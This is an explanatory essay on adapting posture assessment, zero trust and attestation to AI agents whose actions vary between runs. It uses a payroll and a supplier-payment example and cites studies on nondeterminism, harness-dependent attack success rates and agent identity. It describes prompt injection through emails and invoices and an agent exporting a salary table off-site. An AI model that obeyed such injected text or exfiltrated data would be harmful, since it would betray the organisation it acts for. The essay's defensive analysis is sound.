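# Posture assessment for AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run

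## How access control checks the condition of whoever asks for access

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use what. In its simplest form, it relies on identity. A password shows who is asking, and a list shows what that person may open. But a stolen or infected laptop can carry a valid password, so many organisations also check the machine itself, including whether it has the latest patches and whether its firewall is on. Security engineers call a machine's security-relevant condition at the time of the decision its posture. Posture assessment means collecting evidence about that condition and comparing it with a policy.

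Suppose a payroll clerk tries to open the payroll system from a company laptop. Software on the laptop reports that the latest security patch is installed and disk encryption is on. Both meet company policy and the clerk's password is correct, so the system grants access. These checks don't prove that the laptop is harmless, but their results remain fairly reliable after the check. For example, if disk encryption is on at nine o'clock, it will still be on at eleven unless somebody turns it off.

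Suppose an AI agent takes the clerk's place. An agent is a language model with instructions, tools and surrounding software that lets it take actions. The company asks it to list every employee whose pay changed in March. The agent passes every available check. It has the right model version, the right instructions, valid credentials and a fully patched server. On one run (one attempt at one task, from start to finish), it queries the March changes and writes the list. On another run of the same task, with the same set-up and the same check results, it uploads the whole salary table to an outside file-sharing service and works out the list from there.

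The two runs can differ because the software running a language model usually chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, at random. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If "query" has a probability of 0.95 and "export" 0.03, the software will draw "export" about three times in a hundred. The model computes its next probabilities from the text with the drawn token added, so an unlikely draw early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. The agent's surrounding software turns this text into actions. When the model produces output in an agreed format, typically the name of a tool followed by its arguments, the software runs the tool (a database query, say, or an email), adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model produces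 a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

### The parts of an access decision

The terms used in access control are older than AI agents and fit them reasonably well. The subject is the person, device, program or agent that asks for access. The resource is what the subject asks for, such as a database, a printer or a payroll application. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the main reference document on zero trust from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already includes applications and other non-human entities among subjects.

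The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the subject acts. The distinction rarely matters when a clerk uses a laptop directly, but it does when an agent acts for the clerk. The agent is then the subject and the clerk is the principal, and their rights need not be the same. Even if the clerk is entitled to export the salary table, the agent should not necessarily be able to do so on every task.

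The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues split the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement points to open or close a connection. The enforcement point may be software on the laptop, a gateway in front of the payroll database, a portal that all requests pass through, or a combination of these.

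The location of the enforcement point matters a good deal because it cannot apply further rules to traffic that has already passed it. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport security checkpoint, beyond which passengers and crew mix in the boarding area and everyone is treated as trusted. They advise making the trusted area behind each checkpoint as small as possible, which in practice means moving the checkpoint closer to the resource.

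### From network admission to zero trust

Posture assessment began as a check on machines connecting to a network. By 2008 Microsoft, Cisco and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, all had schemes that compared a machine's configuration with an organisation's policy before or after it joined the network, but the schemes did not work together well. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set out to fix that. Its requirements document, *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (RFC 5209; Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008), gave posture a definition that has lasted: the "configuration and/or status of hardware or software on an endpoint" so far as it bears on security policy. An endpoint is any device that can connect to a network.

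In the model described by Sangster and colleagues, small programs on the endpoint, called posture collectors, each report on one feature, such as the firewall or the patch level. Matching programs on a server, called posture validators, compare each report with policy, and a broker combines their results into one decision. In one example, an employee comes back from vacation and boots an office desktop. The desktop passes the firewall and anti-virus checks but lacks a recent patch for a serious vulnerability. The network puts it in a restricted zone. The desktop then downloads the patch, requests access again, and gets full access.

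The overall decision can differ from an individual verdict. In another example, a shared school computer has its anti-virus software switched off but still counts as compliant, because the school's policy allows that on a machine with current patches and a working firewall. The student who asked for the check gets a warning along with the pass. A pass therefore means that the machine met the policy, which may be looser than someone relying on the pass assumes.

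The server can also request only information for which somebody has defined an attribute, a named data element such as the operating system version. This matters little for laptops, where the important settings are few and well known. An attribute for how a program tends to treat salary data would be much harder to define.

An attacker who got past network admission checks could often move from machine to machine without meeting another check. The Jericho Forum, a security group, was arguing against trust based on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named the alternative zero trust. Google built one of the best-known versions, BeyondCorp, for its own staff. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* states that the network a person connects from must not determine which services that person can reach. A device inventory service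 continuously collects the state of known devices, a "trust inferer" uses that state to determine the highest tier of access each device may have, and a central engine controls access to the services.

These checks depend on routine record-keeping. In *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world*, Saltonstall (2018) advises other companies to start with an authoritative list of the computers their employees use.

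Rose and colleagues turned these ideas into general guidance in NIST Special Publication 800-207. An organisation grants access per session, with the least privilege the task needs, under a policy that uses the observable state of the subject and its device and may also use behaviour. Trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently" and not right before the session. A preliminary draft of NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists what its example systems check when a request arrives: identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the sensitivity of the resource, location, and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. Checking behaviour as well as configuration goes well beyond the patch check of 2008.

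### The trust algorithm

SP 800-207 describes a "trust algorithm" that uses all this information to grant or deny access. It takes five kinds of input.

| Input | What it holds | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource wanted, and details of the requesting software | The clerk's browser requests the payroll application |
| Subject database | Who the subject is, its attributes and privileges, sometimes its past behaviour | The clerk belongs to the payroll team |
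| Asset database | The recorded state of each device, for comparison with the state observed now | The laptop is company property; patch and encryption match the record |
| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for this resource | Second sign-in factor, no access from abroad |
| Threat intelligence | News of current attacks and malware, usually from an outside service | No reports of suspicious traffic from this laptop |

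An organisation can combine the inputs in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the subject meets every condition set for that resource. A score-based algorithm multiplies a value from each source by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose sign-in counts for 0.4, device state for 0.4 and location for 0.2. A clerk with a good sign-in and a healthy laptop, working from an unfamiliar hotel network, scores 0.8. That meets a calendar's threshold of 0.6 but not a payroll system's threshold of 0.9, so the payroll system might refuse the clerk or allow read-only access.

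Scores adapt better than checklists to mixed evidence, but unlike checklists, they let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A score of 0.8 depends on weights that the organisation or its vendor chose, so it does not mean that eight sessions in ten will end well. Rose and colleagues expect administrators to adjust the weights and criteria during a tuning phase until the policies are effective and people can still do their jobs, but this does not turn the score into a measured rate.

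The other choice is whether to consider the subject's history. A singular algorithm judges each request alone, which is fast but can miss an attack that stays within the subject's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also takes past requests into account. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and then asks for more than 100, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert, while a singular one would not because each request is permitted on its own. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure can support them.

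That preference seems right for stolen passwords, since a thief rarely shares the owner's habits. It is weaker against a subject whose harmful acts look like its ordinary ones. An employee who takes 25 records a day for a bad purpose would never trip the alert in the example. The method also needs a subject with settled habits, whether fixed rules judge the behaviour or, as in some designs for agents, another model does.

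### Attestation

The checks described so far rely on the laptop to report its own condition, so malware that controls the laptop can send back whatever answers satisfy the policy. The main remedy is attestation, which is signed evidence that a system is running a particular configuration. A part of the machine that the rest of the machine cannot easily tamper with produces this evidence.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to release anything. One of the paper's examples of a relying party is a server holding payroll data.

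The machine typically collects the evidence as it starts. Code in read-only memory runs first and measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before handing control to it. Measuring usually means computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel in the same way before starting it. Each layer measures the next, and the design must prevent any layer from altering the record of its own measurement. The verifier receives the signed measurements and compares them with reference values, often called known-good values, from the manufacturer or another supplier. Nothing else measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word for it.

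A match establishes that the software is what somebody approved, but not that they were right to approve it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that attestation shows a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The same comparison can in principle cover an agent's model file and instructions, with the same limit.

Evidence can also go out of date. To guard against this, the verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the attester must include in what it signs, so that a recording of an earlier response will be rejected. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The measurements may have been stored since the machine booted, and the signer has to make sure they are still accurate. The relying party can also refuse any result that is older than, say, ten minutes or past a stated expiry time.

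### What a pass takes for granted

A check at nine o'clock justifies access at eleven only if three assumptions hold:

1. The state that matters can be measured.
2. The same state gives the same behaviour.
3. The result stays valid until the next check.

Ordinary devices satisfy these only roughly.

Measurement is imperfect even for laptops. Sangster and colleagues put endpoints that falsely report their condition outside the scope of their model, and they accept that an infected machine could pass the assessment and bring its infection onto the network. Attestation narrows that gap but requires trusting the manufacturer's keys and the factory that installed them, and like posture assessment, it measures the machine and not the clerk using it.

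Posture checks assume that a device in the same condition will behave the same way. This assumption mostly goes unstated, probably because it is nearly true of the things these checks examine. A firewall with given rules, for example, blocks the same traffic from one day to the next. But conventional programs can have faults that depend on timing, a compliant laptop can still fall to an attack that no patch yet covers, and a clerk can copy salaries from a flawless machine. Organisations accept these limits because the check supports only a narrow claim, that certain known weaknesses are absent, and they rely on logs, contracts and managers to oversee the clerk's conduct.

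Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that a freshness rule can only limit how old the evidence is. For laptops, a workable answer is to check again when something changes. In one case that Sangster and colleagues describe, an employee in human resources accidentally turns off the desktop firewall. Monitoring software on the machine detects and reports the change, and the server requires the firewall to be turned back on before the desktop can stay on the network. This works because software can detect when a firewall is switched off. No such event occurred between the payroll agent's two runs, so nothing would have prompted a second check.

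## What varies between runs of an AI agent, and which assumptions that breaks

The payroll agent passed the same checks twice but behaved differently afterwards each time. Random sampling is the usual explanation, but three other causes can have the same effect, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | How it could change what the payroll agent does | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software draws "export" instead of "query" | Always taking the most probable token, or repeating the same random numbers |
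| Numerical differences | The server rounds its sums differently when it is busy | Software that keeps the order of arithmetic fixed |
| Changed context or tool results | The database query times out, or a file contains new text | Replaying recorded inputs, which works only in tests |
| Changed components | The provider replaces the model overnight | Fixing the version of every part |

### Random sampling

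The software computes the probabilities it draws from using a score for each token. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a probability of 0.64 of looking up the order, 0.20 of escalating the case, 0.14 of asking a question and 0.02 of denying the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.87 and the probability of denying the request falls to 0.001.

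At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. Alternatively, it can keep drawing but start its random number generator from a fixed value, called a seed, so that the draws repeat. Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration uses two copies of GPT-2, a small older model. With the same prompt, seed and software on an ordinary processor, the two copies should draw the same 40 tokens.

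Temperature 0 can make an agent worse at its job. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two kinds of surrounding software, on 500 bug-fixing tasks. They ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature recommended by the model's developers, for a total of 60,000 runs. With the simpler surrounding software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Because the effect differs between models, a company would have to measure it for its own agent.

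A fixed seed avoids that loss because the software still samples. But it also repeats one arbitrary sequence of draws, so if that sequence leads the agent to export the table, the agent will do so every time it gets that input.

### Numerical differences that remain at temperature 0

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, where always taking the most likely token should in principle make it repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

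The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Rounded to three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding 4 + 4 first makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A server usually processes many customers' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that suits the batch's size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the text after it can then differ.

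A language model server can answer the same request differently because its output also depends on other customers' requests. It would repeat itself exactly if every customer sent the same requests again, but no single customer can arrange that. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results when repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor.

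These small differences can decide whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Neither run had called a tool before they split, so tool results could not have caused the split. Across the study, temperature 0 delayed the first split but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first split moved from token 5 to token 56.

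Hardware also affects a model's output. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size could change one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and its response length by 9,000 tokens, again without random sampling.

For rare violations, rounding probably matters less than sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters mainly between 0.2 and 0.8. So rounding will not directly turn an "export" with a probability of 0.03 into the top choice. It could still do so indirectly, by changing which of two about equally likely words the model picks early in the run, if that word then makes "export" likely.

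Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so slows responses. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some tuning. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found in *CoRun* that such routines cut a server's output by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can slow a whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators mostly use the technique for debugging and verification.

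Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size while generating the answers, so that most of the ordinary fast routines always add in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the rewritten routines. The guarantee of repeatability holds only for the same model weights, hardware and software. It rests mainly on a mathematical proof, because the test compared at most eight tokens per prompt, far too few to catch a split like the one at token 103. The method suits large offline batches, but with a single active request and a lot of padding, it was slower than the rewritten routines.

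A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts slower service, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers offer a seed setting but promise only a best effort at repeatability, because their underlying systems can change.

### Changed context, tool results and components

An agent at work rarely gets the same input twice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that varying tool responses can send an agent down different paths even when the software always picks the most probable token. Retrieved documents, stored memory, the clock, the list of available tools and the surrounding software's handling of errors and retries can all differ too. If the payroll database is slow and the March query times out, the model receives an error message instead of the rows, and exporting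 the whole table may become the most probable next step.

Testers can remove this cause by recording tool results and replaying them, or by simulating the tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test with ten simulated tools, including a calendar and an email service, which always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between runs then has to come from the model. Neither method helps once the agent is in use, because it needs current data. A payroll agent, for example, has to read the current payroll. A company can limit what the agent reads, but that makes it less useful.

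The most familiar cause of variation between runs is a changed component. A provider may update the model, an engineer may edit the instructions, or a supplier may alter a tool. As with laptops, the remedy is largely to keep versions fixed, record them and check again when one changes. A company that runs the model on its own servers has to maintain the fixed version and wait somewhat longer for improvements. A company that uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider to offer a fixed version and leave it unchanged.

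### A repeatable agent can still be unsafe

If all of these remedies made an agent perfectly repeatable, it would take the same action each time it got the same input. A test on 10,000 inputs would still show only what it does on those 10,000. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens. They are counting possible outputs, but the number is the same for inputs. Although most of those sequences are gibberish, the sensible ones far outnumber the inputs any test could cover. The payroll agent might return the right list for every request in the test, then export the whole table the first time an apostrophe in a surname breaks its query.

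An agent that always acts the same way on identical inputs may still act differently when the input changes slightly. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which altering spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially changed a model's performance. If the agent's instructions include today's date, its input changes every day, so yesterday's test gives little certainty about how it will act today.

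An agent can also fail consistently, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* observes. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, a commentary, argues that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) is easier to exploit if it works every time, though an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need it to.

Repeatability is more useful for diagnosis. With good logs, an investigator can replay a bad run, and an engineer can tell whether a new instruction or tool changed the agent's behaviour.

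### How the causes affect the three assumptions

Changing context breaks the assumption that a verifier can measure all the state that matters. A verifier can take a fingerprint of the model and the instructions, but not of a file that will be written after the assessment and then read by the agent. If the model is hosted, the customer also cannot inspect the server it runs on, because someone else operates it.

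Random sampling directly breaks the assumption that **the same state gives the same behaviour**. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview five times on each task, at its usual temperature and in the more elaborate of their two kinds of surrounding software. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so on about 37% of tasks the same set-up produced both successes and failures. These results are for bug fixes, not security violations, but the assumption fails in the same way for both.

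Numerical differences also break this assumption. It might hold if the state included every other customer's requests, but then nobody could measure the state.

**The result stays valid until the next check.** This assumption can fail within days when components change, though a new check after each update mostly solves that. It can fail within seconds when the context changes, because every tool result adds text that may alter what the agent does next. A check would have to run before every action to keep up, and it would then be judging the action as much as the agent's condition.

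### The undecidability argument

In *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that no method can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent is safe. By "safe" they mean that the agent will never produce actions outside its permissions, whatever input it receives.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Shi and colleagues take it that an agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation a computer can. They then reason as follows:

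1. Suppose a perfect verifier exists that can label any agent safe or unsafe.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent with instructions to ignore outside requests, simulate M on w, and delete the system's root directory if and only if M stops.
3. Give this agent to the verifier. "Unsafe" means that M stops on w, and "safe" means that it never does.
4. The verifier has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect verifier exists.

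They extend the argument to systems that judge each action in its context. Listing the files in a directory looks harmless but may be a step towards deleting them, and predicting the whole sequence of actions runs into the halting problem again. They also use Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to argue that there can be no perfect filter for inputs that would make an agent depart from its intended behaviour.

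The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the survey draws from it. The construction does not depend on chance, so the agent in step 2 could be deterministic. The same reasoning applies to the browser on the clerk's laptop. Organisations have used laptops for decades without a perfect verifier, so undecidability cannot be what makes agents harder to assess.

The theorem also concerns arbitrary agents, and many particular agents are easy to judge. Shi and colleagues mention one that does nothing and is therefore always safe. An agent whose only tool returns the March pay changes cannot export the salary table, whatever text the model produces. Real agents also run under limits on steps, memory and time. If everything they interact with is limited too, an assessor could in principle check every case, but in practice there are too many.

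Risk can be quantified beforehand, although Shi and colleagues also claim that undecidability makes this impossible. We can estimate how often an agent breaks a rule under stated conditions without determining what it would do on every possible input, just as an insurer can price cover for a fleet of cars without predicting each crash. The estimate will be uncertain and may not carry over to other conditions.

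Most importantly for access control, the theorem limits what we can predict about a program, but we can still block its actions. A reference monitor is an enforcement point that every action must pass through and that the program cannot alter. It can refuse to delete the root directory without knowing whether M will ever stop. If M runs forever, no request to delete arrives, and if M stops, the monitor blocks the request. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the classic account of what such a monitor can do, explains that it can enforce a rule, such as "send nothing after reading this file", if a violation shows up in the steps the program has taken so far.

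Some rules fall outside that limit, as one of the survey's own examples shows. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to look for password reset links. If the monitor's only input is a request to read email, it cannot distinguish the two. A narrower permission helps when somebody can specify in advance which messages the task needs. Otherwise the monitor cannot separate proper from improper use, and this part of the survey's concern holds without any theorem. The survey's proposed remedy, a Safety Margin Ratio that compares trust with risk, is also used to decide on individual actions at runtime.

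### People vary too

One may object that little of this is new. A clerk who passed a background check in January may copy the salary table in June. Organisations cannot prove that the clerk is safe, and they do not try to. They give the clerk only the access the job needs, require a second signature for large payments, and keep and review logs. These controls do not require the clerk to behave the same way every day, so they may also work for agents.

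The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI and Zero Trust* (2025) takes this position, calling an agent "just another principal" (its word for the subject that makes a request) and "an old identity wearing a new hat". Its example is an agent that books travel for an executive who flies only Delta and stays only at Marriott hotels. The policy allows those bookings within a date range and a budget, and a policy decision point checks each request against these conditions. The article reports no tests, but its argument fits what a reference monitor can do, since it can enforce a spending limit whether the subject is careless, dishonest or random.

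TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* disagrees, arguing that service accounts, the identities under which ordinary programs run, mostly give the same output for the same input, while agents do not and also choose their own steps. In a survey of 400 security leaders by the analyst firm Omdia, a slight majority of identity leaders regarded agents as a separate category. The survey is evidence only of opinion, and Omdia's analysts have business relationships with security vendors. The article's argument also does not answer the comparison with people, who choose their own steps too. Four other differences bear more directly on that comparison.

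Copies of an agent are more likely to share faults than people are. A hundred clerks will probably misread an unclear instruction in different ways because their habits differ. But a hundred agents with the same model and instructions assign the same probabilities to each next token, apart from rounding, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead many. This weakens controls that depend on independent judgement, such as approval of an export by a second agent, but not a fixed cap on the size of an export. People sometimes share faults too, as when half an office falls for the same phishing email.

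Speed matters because many controls on people work after the fact. If one task in a thousand goes wrong, a clerk who does 20 tasks a day will cause a problem about every ten weeks, and a manager has time to deal with it. Agents that do 20,000 tasks a day with the same error rate will cause 20 problems a day. Rate limits, which access control has long had, can slow them down. So faster agents need tighter settings and earlier intervention, but not a new kind of control.

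Sanctions are harder to replace. A clerk who could get away with copying the table may hold back for fear of dismissal or prosecution. An agent has no job or liberty to lose. Its operator can retrain it or switch it off, and the threat of a lawsuit may make the operator more careful, but none of that restrains the agent during a run. Punishment doesn't deter ordinary programs either, but organisations cope because the code allows a program only a few fixed actions. An agent has much of the clerk's freedom of action, and punishment doesn't deter it. The lack of deterrence matters most where the rules permit an action and only its purpose is wrong, as with the email search, which is also where a monitor is weakest.

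The last and largest difference is that text can redirect an agent. People also fall for fraudulent messages, but a clerk who finds "send the salary table to this address" in a supplier's invoice can usually tell that the employer did not write it. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and Shi and colleagues identify this blurring of instructions and data as the reason prompt injection is so hard to filter. Existing controls still limit the damage, for example by preventing the agent from sending files outside the company. But an agent with a genuine login that passes every posture check can still make a request that serves whoever wrote the invoice.

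## Define exactly which system is being assessed

Assessors must define the agent, the rule and the tasks before they can measure how often the agent breaks the rule. For example, a company might let an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads supplier email, checks the company's ledger and issues payments of up to $10,000. It handles 1,000 tasks a day, each starting with one email. The rule is that an approved invoice must support each payment.

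"Support" also needs a definition, or two testers will count violations differently. A payment is supported if an authorised employee has approved the invoice, the payment matches the invoice's supplier, bank account and amount, and nobody has already paid it. A payment that fails any condition is a violation, whether the agent misread a number or a fraudster wrote the email. If one run in a thousand contains a violation, the company has about one such run a day.

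### Why the model is the wrong unit

The software around a model, which researchers often call the harness or scaffold, determines what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens after an error. A company that checks only the model's published safety scores could miss the effects of this software.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and harness by attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal. Changing the harness could alter the same model's rate more than fourfold, and it also changed which model was safest. *ClawSafety* (2026) found a smaller effect. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one harness and 48.6% in another. Instructions hidden in email, a danger for the payment agent, succeeded 60.5% of the time on average.

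*Trojan Horse* (2026), which tested coding agents on poisoned code repositories, concludes that an agent's security depends mainly on the model and that the harness only adjusts it. This is a good reason to choose the model carefully, but assessing the model alone isn't enough, because a harness effect of a few percentage points matters a great deal to a company that hopes for less than one violation in a thousand runs.

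An agent's instructions also affect its results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports more than 18,000 runs of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, in which the information given to the agent affected its results more than model size or the time allowed. About 54% of the variation in outcomes came from repeating the same configuration, so a single test run would not be informative even with a perfect record of the configuration.

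Results also apply only to the class of task tested. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), the configuration that contained attacks best overall scored lowest on attacks through reusable skills (stored instructions for particular jobs), with 47.0 compared to the top score of 70.0. Likewise, a payment agent that does well on routine invoices may do badly when a supplier asks to change its bank account.

### The configuration record

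*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, counts permission policies and limits on steps, retries and time as part of what a test evaluates, along with the model, harness, interfaces and environment. For the payment agent, the record could look like this.

| Part | What the company records | Changes that void earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Task class | One English email from a registered supplier, leading to at most one payment of up to $10,000 | New kinds of task, supplier or language; a higher limit |
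| Model | Open-weight model on the company's own servers; version and hash of the model file | Any new version, including a compressed copy |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed, at most 2,000 tokens per reply | Any new setting |
| Instructions | Full text and hash of version 14 | Any edit |
| Tools | Read email, read ledger, issue payment; the code and description of each | A new tool; new code or a new description |
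| Memory | Empty at the start of every task | Any text carried over from one task to the next |
| Surrounding software | Version and hash; at most 30 steps and two retries; no sub-agents | A new version or new limits |
| Credentials | The agent's own identity; read access to mailbox and ledger; payments up to $10,000 | Any additional right |

Tool descriptions belong in the record because the model reads them as text, so rewording one is much like editing the instructions. Agents can also acquire tools while in use. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code, which acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace while its credentials stay valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the full tool list into the certificate, so that any change to the tools invalidates it. For closed-source tools, though, the hash covers only the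 name, version and interface, so a supplier could change the underlying code without changing the hash.

Earlier results can remain valid after some changes, such as renewing an expired credential with the same rights. They usually remain valid after a right is removed too, but if the company halves the payment limit, for example, the agent may start splitting invoices into two payments. Most small edits to the instructions are probably harmless, but nobody can tell which ones without testing. It is therefore practical to collect edits into occasional releases and test each release instead of each edit.

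### Giving the agent its own identity

Many early deployments give the agent an employee's password, so the logs cannot show whether the employee or the agent made a payment. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. They warn against broad rights and long-lived keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. They also warn against asking users for approval too often, because they learn to click "allow" by reflex.

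The post draws on public comments about a February concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

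*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. It still describes the demonstration project as planned, although NIST published design tenets in October. Neither the concept paper nor the August post covers measuring how often an agent breaks a rule.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a persistent identity for the agent, short-lived credentials for each running copy, and a record of the code and model versions in use. When the agent acts for a user, the credential should name both.

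A credential alone does not show what is running. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present a correctly issued one while running a compromised model. Attestation closes that gap. Applied to the payment agent, the procedure recommended by the Coalition for Secure AI would work roughly as follows:

1. The company signs the configuration record and registers the agent under its own name, with a named owner.
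2. A server loads the agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, and measures each component as it loads.
3. The environment creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurements, the public key and a fresh number from the verifier.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the signed record. If they match, it issues a credential that lasts a few minutes.
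6. The agent signs each payment request with its private key and attaches the credential. The payment service checks both before it applies its own rules.

The hardware measures only what engineers have set it up to measure. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not every deployment includes the model file in the measurement. The payment company would also have to include the instructions, tool descriptions and sampling settings. A design in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) saves time by measuring in layers, adding only the new components to measurements it already holds.

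### What attestation proves

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested configuration checks against several kinds of attack in a simulated group of organisations. The tests used five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions, for 75 trials in most cases. Turning on attestation raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when a different model was swapped in, from 27% to 100% for altered instructions, and from 81% to 100% for a tampered tool. Without attestation, the system missed every model swap because the replacement did the job and nothing in its output showed that the model had changed.

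These perfect scores are almost guaranteed, since comparing two hashes catches any difference between them. The result for prompt injection is more informative. The system stopped 52% of those attacks both before and after attestation, so about half still got through even though the agents were running the approved model, tools and instructions.

The checks also ran in the same process as the agent and relied on measurements from the host machine, so an attacker who controlled the host could have falsified them. Sokolov tested a hardware-style design on a software emulator. The design accepted an unmodified system, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected a replayed signature and a forged record of what the agent had done. This single small demonstration used a stand-in for the model file, so it shows that the protocol can work but not how it performs on real hardware.

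Attestation therefore proves which configuration is running, provided that the hardware and the verifier are sound, but not how that configuration will behave. The payroll agent's two runs would have produced matching evidence about the configuration. Sokolov also notes that when the software samples at random, an outsider usually cannot confirm an output by running the model again.

The proof is still useful because it connects test results to the agent that asks for access. Without it, a company could test one configuration and unknowingly deploy another. Attestation can also cover a safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) wraps a private agent in a known filter and has the hardware sign evidence that the filter ran on each input. Without seeing the agent, a customer can then confirm that the filter ran, but not that it would catch a wrong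 payment.

### Attesting behaviour instead

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "attestation" to mean checking an agent's actions against a declared list of what its task needs. Their system, AEGIS, does not check which configuration is running. They built it for high-performance computing clusters, large machines that many researchers share. An agent there may have valid credentials, pick up hostile instructions from a shared file, and leak data through the encrypted connection to its language model, a connection the cluster has to allow.

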